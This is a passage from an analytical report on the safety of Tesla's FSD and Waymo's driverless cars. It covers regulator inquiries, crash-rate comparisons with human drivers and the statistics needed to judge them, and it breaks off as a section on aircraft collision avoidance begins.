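Suppose an early version of a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and a driver who has learned to expect trouble catches 99 out of 100, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. A later version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, or about once in eleven months of average driving. The driver has relaxed by then and catches half of them, so one gets through every 20,000 miles. The car is only twice as safe, even though the software makes one-hundredth as many mistakes. If the driver stopped catching mistakes altogether, the car would be no safer than it was with the early version.

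These numbers are invented, but researchers have seen drivers relax in this way. In a month-long trial published in 2020, researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten people a Volvo that could steer and control its speed under supervision. The drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or letting go of the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance. The sample was small, and taking a hand off the wheel doesn't prove inattention. But the drivers changed how they used the system within a month, even though it did much less of the driving than FSD does.

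Tesla's main safeguard is now a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't work in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In 2026 a US congressman sent the transport department a letter citing 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas. The videos show that the safeguard can fail, but not how often, because people rarely post videos of attentive drivers.

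Tesla's much larger datasets suggest instead that drivers stay attentive when using FSD. Across 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America, only 2.5 percent came within seven seconds after an attention warning. Tesla also reports 67 percent fewer signs of fatigue on highways with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Both results come from Tesla's own monitoring system. In the lane-change figure, a driver asleep behind sunglasses would count as attentive if the camera raised no warning.

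When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", although texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for another Autopilot crash in 2019, leaving the company liable for about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

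### What the regulator found

NHTSA has opened four inquiries since 2021 that bear on how these systems share the driving with a person.

| Inquiry | Cars covered | Reported cases | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's controls on drivers | 2,031,220 | 467 relevant crashes, 13 of them fatal | Closed in April 2024 after a recall |
| Whether the recall worked | More than 2 million | 20 crashes in updated cars when it opened | No published result |
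| FSD in poor visibility | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, 1 of them fatal, and 6 more incidents to examine | Open, at the engineering analysis stage |
| FSD and traffic law | 2,882,566 | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries | Open, at the preliminary stage |

The Autopilot inquiry began in August 2021 with 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency went on to examine 956 crashes. The agency excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function, and the car left the road. In the other 145, the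 car left the road in slippery conditions.

These counts don't give a crash rate, but NHTSA's conclusion didn't depend on one. The agency compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and found that it was easy to engage and did a lot of the driving, which gave drivers confidence, but that its checks on their attention were weak. NHTSA called the result "foreseeable misuse". The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion seven years earlier about the Williston crash.

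In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars to update their software. The update made the warnings more prominent and allowed the car to suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Digital Trends reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. When the agency closed the inquiry in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update was enough. Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update as one reason for the new inquiry. Owners had to choose to turn on part of the remedy. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had shown the changes would improve safety.

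The poor-visibility inquiry concerns a hazard of relying on cameras alone. When Tesla dropped the radar, it added software that should recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images, and warn the driver. In principle, this is the uncertainty flag that the National Academies want from a learned component. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to notice common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

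The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started work on an improved version of the warning software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, that version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes than it knows of, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

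Glare can cause correlated errors because low sun can blind the driver and the cameras at the same time. Radar would be largely unaffected. In July 2026, NHTSA demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, but its letter doesn't describe the document's contents. NHTSA also requested monthly mileage in each driving mode, which it would need to turn its crash counts into rates.

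The traffic-law inquiry concerns mistakes cars make when no obstacle is present. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes six crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on entered a junction against a red light. At least some of the cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. Other cars turned into oncoming lanes or crossed double yellow lines.

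Errors like these are particularly hard for a driver to catch in time. A driver can watch for a truck ahead, but the car itself initiates a lane change into oncoming traffic, and some drivers reported little warning. If two cars approach each other, each at 45 miles an hour, the gap between them shrinks by 60 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver may need to react. NHTSA is therefore examining whether people had enough time to intervene, as well as whether FSD broke the law. It sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) in December 2025.

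Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, shows no recall or closure from either FSD inquiry, and crashes have continued. The journalist Fred Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 killed 82-year-old Stephen Field in New Jersey, and that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was on. In October a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings, which are so heavily redacted that outsiders can learn little about the causes.

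### Tesla's case

In its submission to European regulators, Tesla says that the safety of FSD doesn't depend on flawless driving, because the software works together with an attentive driver, a monitoring system, limits on use and instruction for owners. The company argues that its critics judge the wrong thing and should look at how often this combination crashes. The National Academies take a similar view of learned components in general.

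Tesla reports that cars using FSD had fewer collisions per mile than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features such as emergency braking. The reduction in major collisions ranged from 40 percent on local streets to 69 percent on arterial roads, and was 50 percent on urban collector roads, which link neighbourhoods to the arterials. Cars using FSD also had 48 to 59 percent fewer minor collisions, depending on the class of road, and their automatic emergency braking came on 74 to 84 percent less often.

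The second part of the case is that the system can learn from its fleet's driving. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with FSD, nearly 2 billion of them in 2025, and a fleet that size encounters situations that no test designer would think of. Tesla says that it trains the network on many rare and critical ones. It also asked Europe for exemptions, arguing that rules written for conventional software prevent a system trained on human driving from doing what a good driver would do, such as matching the speed of surrounding traffic.

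Musk has long argued that because people drive with their eyes, a good enough neural network should be able to drive with cameras. He also argues that radar readings that conflict with the camera images only create confusion. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car. If FSD does halve collisions, a cheap system in millions of cars could prevent far more harm than a better one in a few thousand.

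Finally, Tesla reports that its engineers drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD, and ran over 230,000 tests of single situations, such as a roundabout or a crosswalk, without a safety-critical event. The Dutch regulator gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026. Digital Trends reported that an EU-wide vote would happen in December at the earliest.

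This is a serious case, and the comparison by road class is its strongest part. The European mileage adds less than it seems to. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have a major collision about every 2.2 million miles, so even without FSD we would expect only 0.4 major collisions in 793,000 miles. Zero collisions is compatible with a true rate as high as one in about 264,000 miles, and these cars had professional drivers. The drop in emergency braking may mean that FSD gets into fewer emergencies, but emergency braking relies on the same cameras, so an obstacle that FSD misses because of glare may not trigger the brakes either.

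### Reading miles per crash

Tesla's best-known figures compare miles per crash with and without its systems. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports that Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, and one per 993,000 miles for human drivers. Later that year, Tesla published separate figures for FSD. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gives one major collision per 2.9 million miles with FSD, and one per 505,000 miles for the average driver.

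Drivers mostly use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose a person and a system are equally safe, each with one crash per 4 million miles on highways and one per million elsewhere. If the system does 90 percent of its miles on highways, it will average one crash per 3.1 million miles. A person who does 40 percent on highways will average one per 1.4 million. The system will look more than twice as safe because more of its miles are on highways.

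The older Autopilot reports didn't separate highways from other roads, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. Tesla now does, which Koopman calls a good start. This may also explain why The Verge Today gives 699,000 miles per major collision for the average driver and Villpress gives 505,000, since the lower figure would fit city driving. But Tesla concedes that even on the same type of road, it can't adjust for weather, darkness, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers turn FSD off in heavy rain, any crashes that follow count against manual driving.

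Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the US average reflects cars more than 12 years old, many without modern safety features. In Tesla's figures from February 2026, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one major collision per 2.2 million miles, against one per 660,000 miles for the country as a whole. Teslas driven without FSD therefore went 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average car. None of that difference is due to FSD, and most of it must come from newer cars, different owners and different roads.

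The Teslas "without active safety" aren't a fair comparison either. Koopman notes that they are cars from before 2014, which never had the features. Only the newer, manually driven Teslas are a reasonable baseline, and comparing against them cuts the claimed advantage by roughly half or more.

Tesla classes a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset, such as a belt tensioner. A car can kill a pedestrian without setting off either. In the Williston crash, the impact that killed the driver didn't deploy the airbags. They deployed 8.4 seconds later, when the car hit a utility pole. Tesla calculates the US average by dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles in a federal survey of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many towed cars have airbags that didn't deploy, so the US average includes crashes that wouldn't count for a Tesla.

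Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before it, so the company can't blame the driver for a crash after a last-second handover. NHTSA uses 15 seconds in its visibility inquiry and may count a few more cases, but the difference is probably small for serious crashes.

Senator Markey has asked what supports Tesla's broader safety claims. A letter from his office to NHTSA cites Tesla's finance chief, who reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person. The published data don't support a tenfold advantage over comparable Teslas driven without FSD. Some benefit is plausible, but measuring it would require mileage broken down by weather, time of day and driver.

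Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD with a driver supervising it. Suppose this combination has a major collision every 3 million miles. If drivers prevent nine out of ten collisions that the software would otherwise cause, the software alone would have one every 300,000 miles, more than twice the national rate. If they prevent 99 out of 100, it would have one every 30,000 miles. Miles per crash can't distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't count the collisions that drivers prevent.

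### Robotaxis

Tesla began to remove the driver in June 2025, when it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. At first an employee rode in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides with no employee on board. On 3 September it added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board could take over the driving in the usual way.

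The day after the Cybercab's launch, NHTSA began to investigate whether Tesla had properly certified about 1,000 Cybercabs, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?*. Texas had only 45 Cybercabs registered that morning. The investigation concerns compliance with vehicle standards, many of which assume a human driver, and does not assess how well the cars drive.

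In October NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The evidence consists of three videos and four listed incidents, none with a reported crash or injury (UA.News, *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*). NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

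Tesla has reported robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, but the number of crashes alone doesn't show how safe the robotaxis are. Tesla doesn't disclose how many it operates, and a useful crash rate would require the miles they drove, split by whether an employee was on board. A crash-free mile is weaker evidence of the software's safety when an employee is ready to stop the car. Combining the two kinds of miles would repeat the problem with FSD's figures.

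The fleet is probably large enough to show whether its cars have far more or far fewer major collisions than human drivers. If 1,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 36.5 million miles a year. At the national rate in Tesla's own figures, human drivers would have about 55 major collisions over that distance. They would cause only about 0.4 deaths, so a year without a fatal crash would show very little.

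## Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's taxis run with nobody in the driver's seat, so its crash figures, unlike Tesla's miles per crash, reflect how the software performs without a driver to correct it. The company belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, and began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Clubic reports that it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities by autumn 2026. The cars are Level 4 vehicles, so the system itself has to deal with any failure within their operating domain.

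### Sensors, maps and remote help

Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar and lidar back them up in darkness or glare.

Learned models turn the sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, then predict where each object may go. In a simplified example, the models might give a cyclist approaching a parked van a 90 percent chance of swerving around it and a 10 percent chance of stopping. The planning software then compares possible paths for the car. Overtaking at once would save a few seconds but bring the car too close to the cyclist in nine cases out of ten, so the car should wait behind. By contrast, Uber's software in Tempe predicted at most one path for Elaine Herzberg at a time.

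Waymo's safety report describes several backups. A second computer can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, braking and steering have spare systems, and a separate collision avoidance system monitors the road in case the main software misses something.

The cars drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped in advance. A detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights lets the software look for each light in the right place. But roadworks can change the lanes overnight, and then the car has to detect that the map is out of date.

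When the software can't interpret a situation, the car can request more information from a remote employee, though the software still does the driving. Waymo says that an outside audit found this arrangement in line with the industry's best practices. Remote help can work for a car stopped behind a fallen tree, but it is too slow for a car that has one second to avoid a pedestrian. It may also work poorly when many cars need help at once. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. An outage can switch off the traffic lights for every car in the area at once, much as one fault in Gmail sent many retries to the same servers.

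### How Waymo gets 82 percent

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, while the human baseline was 3.77. Multiplying each rate by the mileage gives the number of crashes:

human drivers: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023

Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182

The difference is 841 crashes, or 82 percent of 1,023. Waymo counts a crash no matter who caused it and includes injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

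The table breaks the comparison down by area. The figures in the last two columns are Waymo's rates multiplied by its mileage, so rounding makes them differ from the totals by a crash or two.

| Area | Million miles | Waymo's rate | Human baseline | Crashes expected of humans | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 |
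| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,023 | 182 |

San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of the miles but more than half of the expected crashes. Without it, the reduction would be 73 percent. The headline figure therefore depends a good deal on whether 6.71 is the right baseline for San Francisco.

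Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, excluding freeways. They weight the records by where Waymo's cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 80 percent of their driving in the centre, the fair baseline is 5.2, the rate for human drivers who split their driving the same way. The method can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so a taxi fleet that works long evenings may be at a disadvantage in the comparison.

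The baseline also includes a correction for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 corrects for this. Without the correction, the baseline would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. Some correction is fair, because Waymo has to report every injury crash to NHTSA. But the 32 percent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ from city to city.

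Waymo applies no correction to the counts of crashes in which an airbag opens, so they provide a check. Its cars were in 0.29 such crashes per million miles, compared with 1.61 for human drivers, which is again 82 percent fewer.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes also roughly doubles the baseline, and it is the correct choice. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, each driver has had one crash in 100 miles, although the police record one crash in 200. Waymo counts its own cars, so it has to compare them with human-driven cars.

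The reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they were in 15. They were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of the expected 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of the expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a careful driver can do little about a car coming from behind.

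The reduction in injury crashes was also 82 percent in Waymo's two previous updates, at 170 million miles and at more than 220 million. But these figures are cumulative, so they respond slowly to changes in the crash rate. If the rate had doubled in the last 50 million miles, the total reduction would have dropped only to about 79 percent.

### The insurers' study

Waymo chose the method behind these figures, so an independent study is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. It removed minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

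The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies testing or running driverless cars had sent to NHTSA. After deleting duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They discarded those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching a car. That left 736. They read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted "maybe" as yes, which worked against the driverless cars, and kept only 159. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car driving without a human driver.

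| | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| Injury crashes, all cities | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Over about 50 million miles, chance alone could plausibly move the overall figure of 68 percent anywhere between 60 and 75 percent. The degree of injury was unknown in seven of Waymo's 64 crashes. Even if all seven had caused injuries and none of the human drivers' unknown cases had, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 72 percent.

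The result for Austin, which IIHS's news release rounds to 4 percent, is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost 90 percent below the human rate to more than three times as high, so they are practically no evidence of how Waymo compares with human drivers in Austin. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and, by its own count, had 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

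Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in San Francisco had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's baseline. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Waymo's baseline covers the busy streets its taxis use, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs. Waymo's baseline better matches where its cars drive, but IIHS's is simpler and harder for a company to adjust in its favor. Even against IIHS's baseline, Waymo had 76 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

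In the study's two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 13 times and hit another vehicle twice. Their rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91 percent below the human rate. Their rate of being hit was 40 percent below the human rate, but that difference could just barely be due to chance.

Forty-one percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. TechSpot finds the difference surprising because lidar and radar don't need daylight, but the figures are shares of crashes, not crash rates. A taxi that does half its driving at night would have a large share of its crashes at night even if darkness made no difference.

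IIHS had to get the mileage from Waymo because no federal rule requires companies to publish it. The other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Old cars, drunk drivers and empty taxis

Critics object that the human baseline includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and cars much older than Waymo's, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo drives better than an attentive person in a new car.

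Waymo replies that its comparison answers a different question, which is how the number of crashes changes when its taxis replace ordinary driving. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers in the same way, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. Waymo does use a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it applies the model to simulated conflicts.

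The age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's claim rate was therefore 8 percent of the overall rate and 10 percent of the rate for newer cars, which means that newer cars had only about a fifth fewer injury claims than cars overall.

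Another objection is that some Waymo cars are empty when they crash, so they have no passengers who could be hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo car with nobody inside. Only 6 of these 31 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, nearly 40 percent more. Waymo points out that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, and an airbag opens whether or not anyone is in the car.

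The table adjusts Waymo's own figures for these objections. The adjustments are rough, and the last line is deliberately pessimistic, because dropping the correction for unreported crashes altogether is unfair to Waymo.

| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Only newer human-driven cars | 0.67 | 3.02 | 78% |
| As if Waymo's cars were never empty | 0.93 | 3.77 | 75% |
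| No correction for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| All three changes | 0.93 | 2.05 | 55% |

The last line still includes drunk and distracted drivers. To match Waymo, attentive drivers would need a crash rate less than half that of the average driver of a newer car, which some very good drivers may achieve. Waymo's crash data can't yet show how its cars compare with attentive drivers. This comparison matters in practice because China's new standard uses an attentive driver as its baseline.

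### How many miles show safety

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. Suppose a fleet has an average of r fatal crashes per mile and each crash is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is close to

P = e^(−rn)

If the fleet has driven n miles without one, r could still be above zero, and luck could explain the clean record. The usual convention is to rule out any value of r for which such luck would have a probability below 5 percent. Setting P to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains:

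r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3 million miles without a fatal crash, for instance, the true rate could be as high as one per million miles. The formula can be rearranged as n = 3 / r, where n is the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than r. Americans have 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need about 273 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016. They used a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover.

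Waymo reached 271 million miles in June 2026, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three such crashes. In San Francisco, a collision involving at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo doesn't appear to have been at fault in any of them.

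A comparison that ignores fault has to include these fatal crashes, and each one raises the mileage needed. If n is the number of miles driven, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 3.0 / n with no fatal crashes, 4.7 / n with one, 6.3 / n with two and 7.8 / n with three. The first two crashes fall within the 271 million miles, so the bound is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

The human rate should then count vehicles involved in fatal crashes, not people killed. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, we would expect human drivers to be in six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo's two is a good sign, but drivers with exactly the human rate would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. The human rate also covers more fast roads, where crashes are deadlier. Only 8 percent of the human crashes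 in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with nearly half of Waymo's. On the streets Waymo uses, human drivers would probably have had fewer than six fatal crashes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

Other serious crashes in 2026 also began with human drivers. In July, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart and swerved into a Waymo. In November, an SUV ran into two Waymos waiting at a junction in Phoenix. Waymo said the SUV was travelling at about 80 miles an hour where the limit was 35, according to Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư*, though police were still investigating.

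Waymo's 271 million miles are plenty for comparing its injury crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo had 182, a count that chance could plausibly put anywhere between about 157 and 210, and human drivers would have had 1,023 over the same distance. Crash counts can mislead without mileage. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but Waymo's driverless mileage in the area grew much faster, from 5 million miles in 2024 to about 62 million in the next 18 months.

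All these figures combine many versions of the software. Waymo now adds about 17 million miles a month, so if a new version came out every month, each would drive about that far. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo about 11. A version twice as dangerous as the last would have about 23, enough to notice. But a month is too short to show a change in the rate of fatal crashes, because even human drivers would have only 0.4 of them. A company therefore has to test an update in other ways before release to find out whether it has made rare, deadly errors more common. Waymo does this through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

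### School buses and closed lanes

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, the car moved off while a student was crossing.

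Waymo updated the software and, in December 2025, formally recalled more than 3,000 cars. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, since most of the reported violations had happened after it. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo had said that every car had the new software by 17 November 2025. The company says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to see the violation and act on it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

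Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions with anyone at these buses. But 25 illegal passes are too few to show whether each pass was nearly harmless or very dangerous. By the formula above, the chance of a collision per pass could still be as high as 3 / 25, or 12 percent. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a separate case from January 2026 in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries.

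Another failure recurred on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police ahead. Waymo stopped its freeway service and in June recalled all 3,871 of its cars.

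The recall filing gives two possible causes. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the car could have detected every cone and still entered the closed lane because the planner gave another hazard higher priority, and a better object detector wouldn't fix that. The seven cars also show how one error can affect a fleet that shares its software.

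Waymo returned to freeways in July with new software. In early November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and several officers had to block its way. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

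The ban is consistent with the 82 percent figure because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. A car also has almost seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 miles an hour as at 25, and the people in a construction zone are on foot. Even a small chance of hitting one of them could outweigh many ordinary miles without a crash.

Other failures don't appear in the crash data either. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were driving into flooded streets. In March, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to The Verge Today. In San Diego, a Waymo stopped on a railway crossing as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car reversed through a barrier, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*.

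### Judging by a single video

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, thinks such incidents get too much attention. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that data from millions of miles should count for more than "a single viral video". He has a good point about crash rates. People remember a taxi on a railway crossing and don't notice the hundreds of injury crashes that didn't happen. If cities had banned Waymo's cars after the first strange video, more people would probably have been hurt.

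The argument is weaker when a video reveals a defect that every car shares. A video of a Waymo driving past a school bus, unlike one of a human driver doing so, is evidence of how thousands of other cars may behave. The 25 recorded cases are unlikely to be a fluke. The crash rate wouldn't reveal the defect until a child was hurt, perhaps several years later.

California's order is consistent with the National Academies' advice to test each scenario separately. Before its driverless cars can use the state's freeways again, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, regardless of their record on city streets.

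## Aircraft collision avoidance, and what safety standards ask of learned components

Software can detect other aircraft more easily than it can detect pedestrians, because aircraft transmit information about themselves. Most carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude, and many also broadcast their position. A collision avoidance system can therefore represent another aircraft with a few numbers, such as its distance and speed, before deciding what to do. Engineers have tried using small neural networks to make that decision, and have proved properties of these networks that nobody can prove of a pedestrian detector.

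### From written rules to a table

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Programmers wrote its rules by hand. The software extends both flight paths in a straight line and, if they pass too close together, picks the gentlest manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold when one aircraft had it, and about 62-fold when both had it and their pilots obeyed. But needless alerts became more common as traffic grew denser, and changing one rule could have hard-to-predict effects elsewhere.

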